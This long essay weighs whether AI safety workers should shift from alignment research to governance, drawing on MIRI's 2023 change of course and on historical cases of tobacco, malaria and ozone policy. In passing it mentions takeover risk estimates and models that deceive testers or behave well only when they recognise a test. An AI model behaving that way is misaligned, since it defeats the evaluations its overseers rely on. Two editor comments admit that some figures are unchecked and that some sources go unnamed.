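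His argument is partly about changing employers. His non-profit, Resolution, does technical work and is hiring, and according to Manifund it has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A researcher who followed his advice by joining Resolution would not have moved to governance.

In defending alignment jobs at companies, Halberstadt also assumes that somebody else would fill the post if the applicant declined. But if that person would be equally good, the applicant does little good by accepting, and her choice should depend on what she could do elsewhere. This assumption therefore supports Irving's case more than Halberstadt's.

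*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that companies and governments are not using safety measures they already know about. The research group SaferAI scored the best company at 35% for risk management. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59%. On this measure, companies could improve a lot without new research, but they would still be 41 points short of a full score.

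The essay accepts that nobody knows how to align superintelligence, but predicts that using today's measures would at least show where they fail. The argument is therefore convincing for current models and their immediate successors. If the main danger comes from systems far beyond human ability, laws requiring today's best practice won't be enough, although a law that slowed development could give researchers time to find something better.

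The essay also cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. He originally thought that going from today's level of political will to a strong international agreement would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. He has since raised the second figure to about 19%. Even the smaller reduction would be enormous, but it depends on fully achieving the agreement. The estimates don't show how much one more advocate would help to bring that about.

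The essay proposes modest changes. It calls for at least as many advocates as researchers in American AI governance, and perhaps three times as many. On Green-Lowe's figures, equal numbers would require about 73 people to switch to advocacy, and three to one would require about 138, all of whom could come from policy research.

Green-Lowe makes a related argument, that the field has more policy ideas than people to promote them. He lists eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail or put in front of legislators. The list shows that publishing an idea is not enough to get it into law. But some of the eleven may have stalled because experienced people saw that they would fail, and the list doesn't separate those from good ideas that nobody promoted. Like the essay, his argument is mainly a reason to move people from policy research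 to advocacy.

### Would companies do the research anyway?

A different argument applies directly to alignment researchers. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models safe, since accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. A profit-maximising company will spend on safety until another dollar would earn more making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the safety work for free, the company can spend less on safety and put the savings into capabilities.

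Suppose the next alignment researcher would add 4 units of risk reduction and the next governance worker would add 3. If companies cut their own safety work by a quarter of whatever outsiders add, the researcher's net contribution is also 3 units. If they cut it by half, the researcher's net contribution is only 2 units, and the governance worker reduces risk more.

Nobody has measured how much companies cut back. A company that does almost no safety research has almost none to cut, and *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* reports that xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have practically no safety teams. The argument also applies only to research that helps a company sell its current products. Work on supervising superhuman systems and attempts to prove that a family of methods must eventually fail have little commercial value for now. The argument therefore gives researchers a good reason to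 leave work that resembles ordinary product improvement, but it gives those doing more speculative research a reason to stay.

Some people go further and argue that fixing today's models can do harm by preventing the accidents that would alarm governments. That argument holds only if the accidents are serious enough to notice but not disastrous, and if governments respond with good laws. So far the accidents of 2026 have led mostly to voluntary measures. That record is a poor reason to leave known faults in systems that millions of people use.

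Companies can also respond to advocacy by spending more on lobbying. If they match every advocate with a lobbyist, much of the benefit of moving people into advocacy disappears. Supporters of advocacy reply that the public distrusts technology companies, so an advocate may accomplish more than an opposing lobbyist. That is plausible for a public campaign, but less so for the details of a bill that few voters will read.

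### Arguments for staying

Carlsmith supports serious work on restraint but thinks giving up on technical progress would be a mistake, even for people who expect alignment to be difficult. He sees many realistic futures, with and without restraint, in which technical work makes a real difference. He particularly values work on making automated alignment researchers safe, because human researchers are scarce and slow. He grants that people would have more reason to concentrate on a ban if they were highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades could save humanity.

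Carlsmith's argument is a good one against moving everyone. It doesn't conflict with Irving's argument, because research can be very valuable as a whole even if the next researcher adds little. To show that nobody should move, Carlsmith would have to compare the next person in research with the next person in governance, and he doesn't try to. Few people want to abandon research completely, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has come close.

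Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that even thoughtful people greatly underestimate how fast knowledge grows. For example, he suspected that effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good, would come to see their promotion of malaria bednets as a distraction from vaccines and from gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a mosquito population. He worried that people who call alignment hopeless are making the same mistake, although he thought public advocacy for strong governance could be valuable.

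The malaria comparison supports research less than it seems to. Bednets saved many lives during the decades it took to develop a vaccine, much as restraint might protect people while alignment research continues. Malaria also doesn't become more dangerous as science advances. One critic asked why fast research progress should be reassuring if research also produces AI capabilities. Ngo answered that nobody knows which of the two problems is easier, and that eminent scientists have often been wrong about what could be done. If nobody knows, neither confident pessimism nor confident optimism about alignment is justified. Ngo's argument therefore does little to help people who were already uncertain decide how much of the field should move.

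Ngo also thinks that people do their best research when a problem fascinates them, which is one aspect of personal fit. Suppose the next typical recruit would do 50% more good in governance than in research. A typical alignment researcher who would be only half as good at governance work as that recruit would do 25% less good by switching, so she should stay in research even though governance needs people more.

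Supporters of advocacy disagree about how common such people are. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that advocacy takes less skill than people assume, and reports that many technical people have done it well, especially alongside colleagues who understand institutions. Green-Lowe has degrees in political science and law, yet he hired specialists with at least ten years' experience on Capitol Hill and regularly followed their advice. Both may be right, but about different tasks. An alignment researcher is well qualified to explain to a legislator how a model deceived its testers, but not to judge which committee would let a bill through.

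### Can governance absorb them?

Even people who would do well in governance need somebody to hire them. Memos written for the February summit broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talent than of funding. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few advisers are available to find and check projects. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the work's importance, but the growth in funding makes its claim of a shortage credible.

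The Center for AI Policy is the most disputed example of how hard it is to build an advocacy group. In two years, its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and wrote a model law that would require developers to get a licence for dangerous systems. Three congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills. The center then ran out of money and closed in 2025. A former employee admits that nobody really knows how much effect the work had.

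Green-Lowe blames the funders, who he thinks favour the kind of work they know. He examined the careers of staff at the main AI safety funders and found the equivalent of 19 people with backgrounds in research and 5 in political advocacy. The tally depends on his judgement about how much experience counts, and people with research backgrounds can still recognise a good advocacy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the funders he examined, did support the Center.

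The former employee thinks the funders set too high a standard for advocacy but also describes serious mistakes by the Center. It lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and two members of the founding team left early. After talking to people who knew the funders, the former employee came to think these mistakes mattered more than they had seemed. Both accounts come from people who lost their jobs when the Center closed, and Green-Lowe says the funders have not satisfactorily explained their reasons.

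Whichever explanation is right, an influx of alignment researchers would not have saved the Center. If it failed because it had hired the wrong people too fast, adding inexperienced recruits would have made things worse. If it failed because funders wouldn't pay for advocacy, it couldn't have paid them. The second explanation matters more for donors, because it would mean that good advocacy groups were short of money and an extra dollar could help them a lot.

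In the United States, gifts to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot make them, but individuals can give to these groups from taxed income. For such donors, advocacy may be the best use of the next dollar even if the field's next employee should go into research.

Governance may also need more than a few new people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that policymakers rarely change their minds until they have heard the same message several times from independent people. If so, the first advocate to visit a ministry may achieve almost nothing while the third achieves a great deal, so the returns from each additional advocate rise before they fall. A field that sent one person to each of ten governments could wrongly conclude that advocacy doesn't work. It would learn more by sending five people to each of two governments.

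### Who should move first

The people who would lose the least by moving should move first. A policy researcher who already knows legislators can become an advocate more easily than an interpretability researcher can. A safety researcher whose employer would quickly replace her would also leave less research undone than the only person working on a neglected theory.

The field could shift toward governance through its newcomers, who have no established career to leave. Between 2010 and 2025, the number of people in technical safety research grew by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would now gain about 130 people a year. If one year's newcomers all went into governance instead, governance would have 619 people and technical research 620, without any current researcher changing jobs. Under the simple rule for dividing a field, that would be the right balance for someone who thought doubling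 either group would do equal good.

That shift would be too fast for advocacy groups alone to absorb. They had perhaps 110 people in total, even counting Americans for Responsible Innovation. The former employee of the Center for AI Policy knew of more than ten fellowships that train AI safety researchers, but none that prepares people to go directly into advocacy. It would be more realistic to send half the newcomers to governance for several years, many of them to government institutes and verification. Researchers with rare skills could then stay in their current work while the field's balance changed.

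<!-- For the editor: the pages behind the February 2026 survey, the 2025 headcount, Green-Lowe's figures, the Center for AI Policy, Ngo's argument and the "companies would do it anyway" argument are marked as background only. Their content is used because the plan asks for it, but the pages are not named or marked. The totals for advocacy staff (79) and for expected 2026 giving (about $1.8 billion) are sums made from the listed figures. -->

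## What happened when organisations and fields made the shift?

At least one well-known alignment group has already moved most of its effort to governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on alignment for almost twenty years, lost faith in its main research programme in 2020, and made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. It is too soon to know how that will turn out, but we know what happened after people working on cigarettes, malaria and the ozone layer faced similar choices decades ago.

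### MIRI gives up its main programme

MIRI had changed direction before. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It later spent some years building a community of people concerned about existential risk, and from 2013 it worked mainly on the mathematical theory of agents.

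In 2017 MIRI began a new, more engineering-heavy programme. Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network in small steps to improve its outputs, and nobody fully understands the resulting network. MIRI hoped to find a practical way of building AI on different foundations that people could understand and align. At the end of 2019 it reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to continue it as their main work.

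Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in how MIRI had done the research, in the difficulty of the subject or in the underlying theory. Only the last two would be evidence about whether alignment is solvable. He stopped partly because he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AI as capable as humans might arrive, and that it was better to look for something with a real chance of finishing in time. Some of his colleagues still believed in the theory and tried to rescue it. MIRI had kept most of the research secret for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, so outsiders couldn't check his judgement or take over the work.

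Soares and Yudkowsky championed the project but ended it themselves, perhaps because they also ran the organisation and would keep their positions whatever it did next. Adner and Levinthal would have expected the project's champions to keep finding reasons to continue.

MIRI didn't turn to governance, though. At the end of 2020 it was considering whether to house a wider range of research, commit to a new approach if it found one, or reuse ideas from the old programme. It resembled the researcher in McCardle and colleagues' model, who drops one project to search for another. During 2021 and 2022 it looked for better plans, supported some smaller research projects, and debated with others in the field. Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

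### Two changes of belief

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had adopted new priorities in 2023. It would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and would explain the danger to a wide audience to support that aim. Research would continue but would probably matter less. MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hope that governments would act.

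MIRI had lost more hope in alignment than it had in 2020, when Soares was writing mainly about its own programme. It had long been pessimistic about other people's proposals, and it now thought that most of the field was working on questions that didn't address the main difficulty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AI reached roughly human level across the board.

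The new hope for government action came from the reaction to ChatGPT and to public warnings about AI. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's staff had not expected politicians to be so interested.

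Either change alone might have been too small to move MIRI to policy. Suppose its work had a 5 in 1,000 chance of averting catastrophe if it stayed in alignment research and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it moved to policy. Research would still be the better choice if its chance fell to 2 in 1,000, or if policy's chance rose to 4 in 1,000. Policy would be better only if both happened. MIRI has published no such figures, but the example fits what it did. It lost hope in its research in 2020, kept looking for other research for two years, and then moved to policy within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

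The evidence for the first change is open to question. One critic complained that MIRI had reached the same conclusion about neural networks as about the very different systems it had imagined in the 2000s. A MIRI employee replied that the argument had never depended on the type of AI, and that systems nobody designs by hand are, if anything, harder to align. That defends the argument, but if MIRI's staff would have been almost as pessimistic about any kind of AI, they can't have learned much about alignment from seeing which kind arrived. They had a better reason for losing hope, which was how quickly AI had advanced.

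The evidence for the second change was mostly that people were paying attention. Reading an article or asking a question at a forum takes little effort, and people would probably have done both even if no treaty was ever going to follow. MIRI itself thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that its other plans were even less likely to. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that trying to influence decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later there is still no halt, so the dissenter was right to expect little from legislatures that soon.

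### What the move has achieved so far

MIRI took a long time to make the shift. It spent most of 2024 hiring and training people for its new teams, about four years after it began to scale back its research. Its technical governance team then drafted an international agreement and joined working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI. Its chief executive testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller, and millions of people watched interviews with them. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking.

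At the end of 2025, MIRI said it was too early to be confident about the book's effect. Much of what it had hoped for happened in 2026, including a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence and calls for limits from the heads of AI companies. But that year there were also more capable models, break-ins by AI agents and a prominent resignation from Anthropic, any of which could have led to the same results without the book. MIRI's influence on whether there will be a treaty is even harder to judge, since there isn't one yet and an advocate's work can be valuable for years before a government acts on it.

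MIRI had little to lose by moving to policy. Its leaders had already given up on the programme that employed many of its researchers, so by 2023 they were choosing between policy and continuing a two-year search that hadn't produced a plan they believed in. An alignment team with a method that seems to be working would give up far more by switching, so MIRI's example is little help in deciding what that team should do.

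One commenter predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would succeed only in discouraging people from technical research. That discouragement hasn't happened on any visible scale, since Coefficient Giving's spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding doubled between 2024 and 2025, though nobody can count the people who read MIRI's arguments and decided not to enter the field.

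MIRI could return to research, though not easily. It still supports a little alignment work, but some of its researchers left when the programme ended. The shift was also a financial risk, because MIRI didn't know how many of its research donors would pay for advocacy. Its reserves were about $16 million at the end of 2024, and it expected them to fall to $10 million by the end of 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years.

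MIRI did not say beforehand what failure would look like, which makes it harder to tell whether the move failed. When a potential donor asked which of its projects had succeeded and how it knew, an employee named the book and the early theoretical work, but said past projects were a poor guide to future ones because MIRI planned to try things it had never done. That may well be true, but it gives a donor little basis for judging MIRI's plans.

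### The less hazardous cigarette

In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The government could try to make cigarettes less dangerous or get people to smoke less. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the government's cancer research agency, put most of its effort into the first approach. A chronology from the National Academies dates the NCI's Less Hazardous Cigarette Working Group to 1968. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the NCI invited tobacco companies to help plan the work because it assumed they wanted safer products and because they had expertise it lacked. The companies would also have to make any cigarette the NCI developed.

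The NCI's plan to develop less harmful cigarettes was reasonable at the time. The CDC's *How Tobacco Smoke Causes Disease* (2010) reports that early studies had suggested that people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes got less cancer, and laboratory work had suggested the same. In 1966 the US Public Health Service recommended a progressive reduction in tar and nicotine. The NCI's mistake was to put almost all the programme's money into one approach. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Safer smoking' debates need to be informed by history, warn health experts* (2003) reports that the programme spent more than $50 million between 1967 and 1980, and that only 3% of this went to other research on smoking, such as how to prevent it or help people stop.

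The technical approach lowered the official tar yields of cigarettes, but those yields were measured by a smoking machine and understated what smokers inhaled. The average cigarette sold in the United States produced 38 milligrams of tar in 1954 and 12 in 1993. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), low-yield cigarettes rose from 2.0% of consumption in 1967 to 81.9% in 1998. People who switched to low-tar brands drew in more smoke from each cigarette or smoked more of them, and many covered the ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers. A test would similarly understate the risk from an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

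Smokers of Marlboro Lights in a Philip Morris study took in no less smoke than before, according to a 1975 company memo quoted by the CDC. Health officials didn't know this, and they didn't agree until around 2001 that decades of changes to the cigarette had brought no measurable benefit. Low-tar brands may even have caused more deaths by reassuring people who would otherwise have stopped smoking.

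The NCI moved from research on the product to research on smokers about twenty years before that evidence was complete. By 1977 critics were saying that the programme did more for the tobacco industry than for public health. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Jimmy Carter* credits the change to a new director, Vincent DeVita, and his head of cancer prevention, Joseph Cullen. The NCI's *Strategies To Control Tobacco Use In the United States* (1991) describes more than 100 controlled trials of ways to reduce smoking that the institute sponsored during the 1980s. The NCI then used the results to design ASSIST, a 17-state project that combined help for individual smokers with media campaigns and tobacco control policies.

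The new approach had powerful opponents. In January 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, called smoking "Public Health Enemy Number One". Politicians from tobacco-growing states told President Carter that the campaign would lose him votes, and Califano was out of office by July 1979. In 1990 the NCI spent $47 million fighting smoking, while the main cigarette manufacturers spent $3.6 billion promoting it. ASSIST aimed to reduce smoking to 15% of adults by 2000, but about 23% of American adults still smoked that year. A field that leaves technical research because the research is failing may find governance difficult too.

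The NCI could have made the change earlier. Cigarette consumption fell after the 1964 report. In the late 1960s, when broadcasters had to give airtime to anti-smoking messages, more people in every major demographic group quit smoking. *Cigarette Smoking and Health Update 1978* (1979), from the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, reports that 50% of men smoked in the mid-1960s and 39% by 1978. Most of that decline came while the NCI was still working on the cigarette, so the later change of course contributed little to it. But the decline does suggest that an approach which received 3% of the programme's money deserved much more.

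It is still not fully settled whether a safer cigarette is possible. Gori, in *Less Hazardous Smokes*, wrote after the Institute of Medicine's report that less hazardous cigarettes can undeniably be made. He had a personal stake, having directed the NCI's programme, but the failure of low-tar cigarettes doesn't prove that every other design would fail. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the … Institute of Medicine Report*, write that the industry's work on a safe cigarette declined in the 1980s, partly because it had failed technically and partly because lawyers worried that a safer brand would create liability for the other brands.

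### Malaria eradication without research

In 1955 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) voted to eradicate malaria. The field shifted from research to a campaign rather than to regulation, since nobody was trying to restrict a dangerous activity. The case still shows what can happen to expertise when a field decides that it knows enough.

The malaria eradication campaign relied on DDT, an insecticide that stayed effective for months after workers sprayed it on house walls. Spraying had already stopped transmission in several places. Mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant by 1951, and supporters wanted to finish before DDT stopped working elsewhere. Critics pointed out that nobody knew how to eradicate malaria in tropical Africa.

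*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the programme's planners assumed that they had all the necessary knowledge and that more research was superfluous. Malariologists, who had been field scientists adapting their methods to each place, now had to manage a standard plan. The planners saw older experts who wanted to change the plan locally as a nuisance, and WHO set up centres to train younger replacements. Countries could get international money only by adopting the plan, and they gave up older measures such as draining marshes. Support for research and the training of new scientists shrank quickly, because neither seemed necessary for a disease that was expected to disappear soon.

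The parasites and mosquitoes then changed in ways the plan hadn't allowed for. By 1960 scientists had confirmed that some malaria parasites resisted chloroquine, the main drug. Mosquitoes in southern Mexico began to avoid sprayed surfaces. The United States, which had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped contributing in 1963. In Sri Lanka, which had been a model for training malariologists, officials failed to respond to four years of worsening figures, and a severe epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. In 1969 WHO's members accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should go back to controlling it.

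By then many programmes had lost the people who could have worked out a new approach. Research recovered slowly, first because the US army needed new drugs during the Vietnam War and then because WHO launched a programme in the mid-1970s, about twenty years after the campaign began. Nájera and colleagues thought that most control programmes still hadn't regained the habit of solving problems in the field. Money was also short, and *The Global Health System* puts international aid for malaria control at under $20 million a year between 1975 and 1994.

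The campaign still helped to remove malaria from large areas, mostly where control had already been working well. The full title of *A sticky situation* refers to the "unexpected stability" of elimination. Economic growth in the same years may deserve some of the credit. The planners were probably right to start spraying while DDT still worked, but they could have done so without running down research. The planners of the later smallpox campaign considered continuing field and laboratory research essential, and they succeeded. Smallpox was an easier target, so research doesn't explain all of the difference, but the smallpox campaign shows that a field can keep its scientists while running a worldwide campaign.

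### Limits before substitutes

Governments began restricting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to protect the ozone layer before replacements were ready for all their uses. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs from refrigerators and spray cans would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. Manufacturers already had alternatives for those, but finding a replacement for refrigeration was harder.

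DuPont, the largest CFC producer, looked for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1980, when further regulation began to seem unlikely. It started again in 1986, when a treaty looked possible, and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. DuPont had the scientists throughout, but between 1980 and 1986 it had no reason to pay them to do this work.

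Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two years earlier, but researchers were still establishing its cause. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the late 1990s, while developing countries got ten more years to comply. Members also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made joining more attractive.

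Research followed quickly. Within months, AT&T and a small chemical firm announced a cleaning fluid, made partly from citrus fruit, that could replace a CFC used on circuit boards. Rival chemical companies shared the cost of testing new compounds for toxicity. In 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 on a complete phase-out in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

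This is good evidence that restraint can make technical research more valuable, as it did in the toy examples of complements. But the earlier research also mattered, because DuPont could talk of five years only after identifying likely substitutes in the 1970s, and governments would have found it harder to agree on a 50% cut if industry had seen no way to make it. The companies also solved only the problem that the rules addressed. Many of the new chemicals were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. Similarly, a limit on AI tied to a particular test could produce models that pass the test but are dangerous in some other way.

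### Early, late and reversible

| Shift | Was the timing right, given what people knew? | Could they go back? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, from alignment to policy (2023) | Too soon to say | Partly. It keeps some research, but part of the old team has left. |
| The NCI, from safer cigarettes to tobacco control (about 1980) | Late. Evidence that people would respond to anti-smoking messages existed by the late 1960s. | Probably. Tobacco companies still had the technical expertise. |
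| WHO, from malaria research to eradication (1955) | Too early to give up research, though not to start spraying | Only slowly. Research took more than a decade to begin recovering. |
| Governments, from studying CFCs to limiting them (1987) | Before substitutes were ready, but after serious damage had begun | Yes. Members could revise the limits, and did so several times. |

WHO and the governments in Montreal both acted before they had a complete technical answer. WHO's planners told scientists that their work was finished, whereas the limits on CFCs gave companies a reason to hire more scientists. In the earlier terms for changing course, the malaria campaign left k low, because anyone who wanted to return to research would find little of its value left. The Montreal Protocol didn't require anyone to leave research.

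The NCI and MIRI both waited before changing course, which is the right choice under the theory of the band of inaction when switching is costly. The NCI's delay is harder to justify than MIRI's, because it could have moved a tenth of its budget to research on quitting smoking at almost no cost, and would have learned much sooner whether that research was worth more.

We can't estimate from four cases how often such shifts go well. These are well-known cases, chosen because each has a clear lesson, and historians are less likely to write about a field that changed course without incident. Even if the four had been picked at random and one had gone badly, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 1% to 81%. Hindsight also affects how we judge these shifts. If low-tar cigarettes had turned out to halve the risk of cancer, historians would probably say that the NCI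 gave up on them too early, even though its leaders would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

AI also differs from all three older cases in ways that mostly make the shift harder to time. WHO took 14 years to revise its strategy, and health officials took about 35 to agree that low-tar cigarettes hadn't helped. On most of the forecasts discussed earlier, there would be less time than that to notice a mistake with AI. People could count malaria cases and measure ozone, but a misaligned model might show no clear sign of danger until it was too late. Extinction would also be permanent, whereas the ozone layer is recovering, though it will probably take until the 2060s over Antarctica.

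The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent, but perhaps the least similar to AI. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to sell the substitutes, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. The makers of CFCs also knew what a substitute had to do and roughly how long it would take to develop. Nobody knows either of these things about aligning superintelligence. A rule that let companies build stronger models once they could show adequate safeguards, as OpenAI has proposed, would give them a similar commercial reason to pay for safety research. But it would work as well as the limits on CFCs did only if regulators could tell real safeguards from ones that merely pass the test. This can be hard to do, and the NCI spent more than a decade on cigarettes that passed the test without being safer.

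<!-- For the editor: the researcher supplied no page on the Montreal Protocol. Everything about it here, including DuPont's research history and the 2% share of revenue, comes from general knowledge and needs checking against a source, as does the figure of about 23% of American adults smoking in 2000. MIRI's January 2024 announcement and its 2025 fundraising post are marked as background only, so their content is used, as the plan requires, but the pages are not named or marked. -->

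## How can a field avoid leaving too early or too late?

The National Cancer Institute worked on a safer cigarette for too long, and the planners of the malaria campaign gave up research too early. The cut-off belief is a rule for one decision-maker who watches the evidence and acts on it, but a field consists of many groups, each with its own budget, reputation and favourite project. Some of the resulting pressures make a field leave research too early, and others keep it there too long.

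### Leaving the work to others

Suppose five research groups work on the same problem, each as productive as the lone decision-maker in the earlier example, and they all see each other's results. A breakthrough by any one of them tells all five that the problem is solvable, so together they should persist for longer than a single group would. Keller and colleagues calculate the cut-off belief for N groups acting together, where μ is again the discount rate divided by the success rate:

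*p\*(N) = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)*

Suppose governance work has a payoff of 0.2 a year (s), technical research on a solvable problem has an average payoff of 1 a year (g), the annual discount rate is 0.1 (r), and each group working on a solvable problem makes breakthroughs at a rate of 0.2 a year (λ). A single group should then stop research when the probability that the problem is solvable falls to 7.7%, and five groups should stop at 2.2%. If the five groups start at 50%, they should do 18.9 group-years of work without a breakthrough before they stop. Following this rule, they will wrongly drop 2.3% of solvable problems.

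A group that cares only about its own rewards will stop sooner, because it bears the full cost of its research while the other four learn just as much from the results. In the symmetric equilibrium, all five groups follow the same strategy and none could do better by changing its own. Research then stops at 7.7%, the same point at which a single group would stop. Together, the five groups do at most 12.4 group-years of work and give up on 8.3% of solvable problems.

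The five groups also start to hold back long before that. By Keller and colleagues' formulas, they do so when their belief falls to about 18.5%, which takes a year and a half. At 15%, each gives about 16% of its time to the problem, and at 10% about 1%. Each group is waiting for the other four, but an observer might think the researchers had run out of ideas.

Taking turns helps, and the more evenly the groups share the work, the sooner it gets done. In theory, they could get close to the 2.2% cut-off by swapping roles more and more often, so that no group expects to be the last one working. A funder that pays for all five can simply ask them all to continue, because it benefits from every group's results.

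Groups can also keep each other working by threatening to stop if anyone else does. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) shows that this threat can remove free-riding completely when evidence arrives in small pieces. It works less well when a single breakthrough would settle the question, because after the breakthrough every group would want to do the research, whatever the others had done before. In that case, the groups can at best work at full strength until they reach the 7.7% cut-off.

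People in laboratory experiments do hold back when they can learn from others. In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) had people in groups of two or three choose repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one. In some groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone, so people could learn from each other's results. In the rest, one person's results gave no information about another's option. When people's beliefs about the risky option were in the range where the theory predicts free-riding, those who could learn from others spent about 51% of their time on it, compared with 78% for those who couldn't. Free-riding may not explain the whole gap, since people who could learn from others also held back when the odds were good enough that waiting made no sense.

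People may explore too little even when they have no one to free-ride on. Hoelzemann and Klein cite several experiments in which people acting alone explored less than they should have. *Be My Guinea Pig*, which describes another experiment with pairs, also finds that players undervalue information. The players were still strategic about who should go first. When only one player in a pair took the risk in the first round, it was the one the theory predicted at least 96% of the time.

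Free-riding can also be expensive outside the laboratory. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* uses drilling records to estimate what oil companies lose by waiting to learn from their competitors' wells. Removing the incentive to wait would raise the industry's surplus by 52%, while perfect information flow would raise it by 24%.

Free-riding should be less of a problem for AI safety groups than for oil companies, because many of them want to prevent the same catastrophe and so value each other's successes. But they still compete for grants, staff and credit, and a group that reports a failure may save its rivals years of work and get little in return. Governance work has the same problem, since a treaty would protect everyone, including those who left the campaigning to others. Free-riding therefore draws people towards whatever benefits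 their own group most, which isn't consistently either technical research or governance.

### When groups hide their results

Groups can often see what others are working on without knowing how well it is going. For example, MIRI kept most of its engineering research secret. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who see each other's choices but not the results. When one player keeps going, the second can't tell whether the first has succeeded or is only trying to look successful to get the second to continue and produce more information.

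This makes both groups persist for longer. If neither succeeds and neither chooses at random, they do between one and two times as much research as would be best for them jointly. With the numbers used above, the best amount is about 15 group-years, so two secretive groups could do anywhere from 15 to 30. With open results, they would do 12.4.

A lack of openness can also lead too many researchers to work on the same agenda. *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) shows that oil companies with private information tend to drill too much where they expect a lot of oil and too little where they don't. If alignment researchers behave similarly, too many groups will stay on a fashionable agenda for too long, while nobody properly tests an unfashionable one.

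### Projects that outlive their prospects

A sunk cost is one that nobody can recover, so it shouldn't affect what to do next. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) tests whether firms ignore such costs by studying acquisitions paid for with a fixed number of the buyer's shares. If the stock market rises between the agreement and its completion, the purchase becomes more expensive for reasons that have little to do with the business being bought. Firms later sold the business at a rate 8% to 9% lower when these accidental costs were at the upper quartile rather than the lower.

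That effect is modest, and not every study finds it. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022) reports an experiment with real money in which people who had invested more were less likely to continue. The researchers did find the usual bias when they asked about imaginary situations, so questionnaires may exaggerate it.

Having only one project may be a greater obstacle to stopping. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young firms that had never developed a drug were more likely than established firms to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second. Their second-phase results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs won approval. If the young firms simply had worse drugs, they should have stopped more often after the first phase.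 Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that the young firms' managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug.

The pattern was stronger among young firms with plenty of cash. That is a concern for a field whose largest funder expected to triple its spending in a year. An alignment institute with a single agenda and several years of funding has a reason to continue with that agenda and the money to do so.

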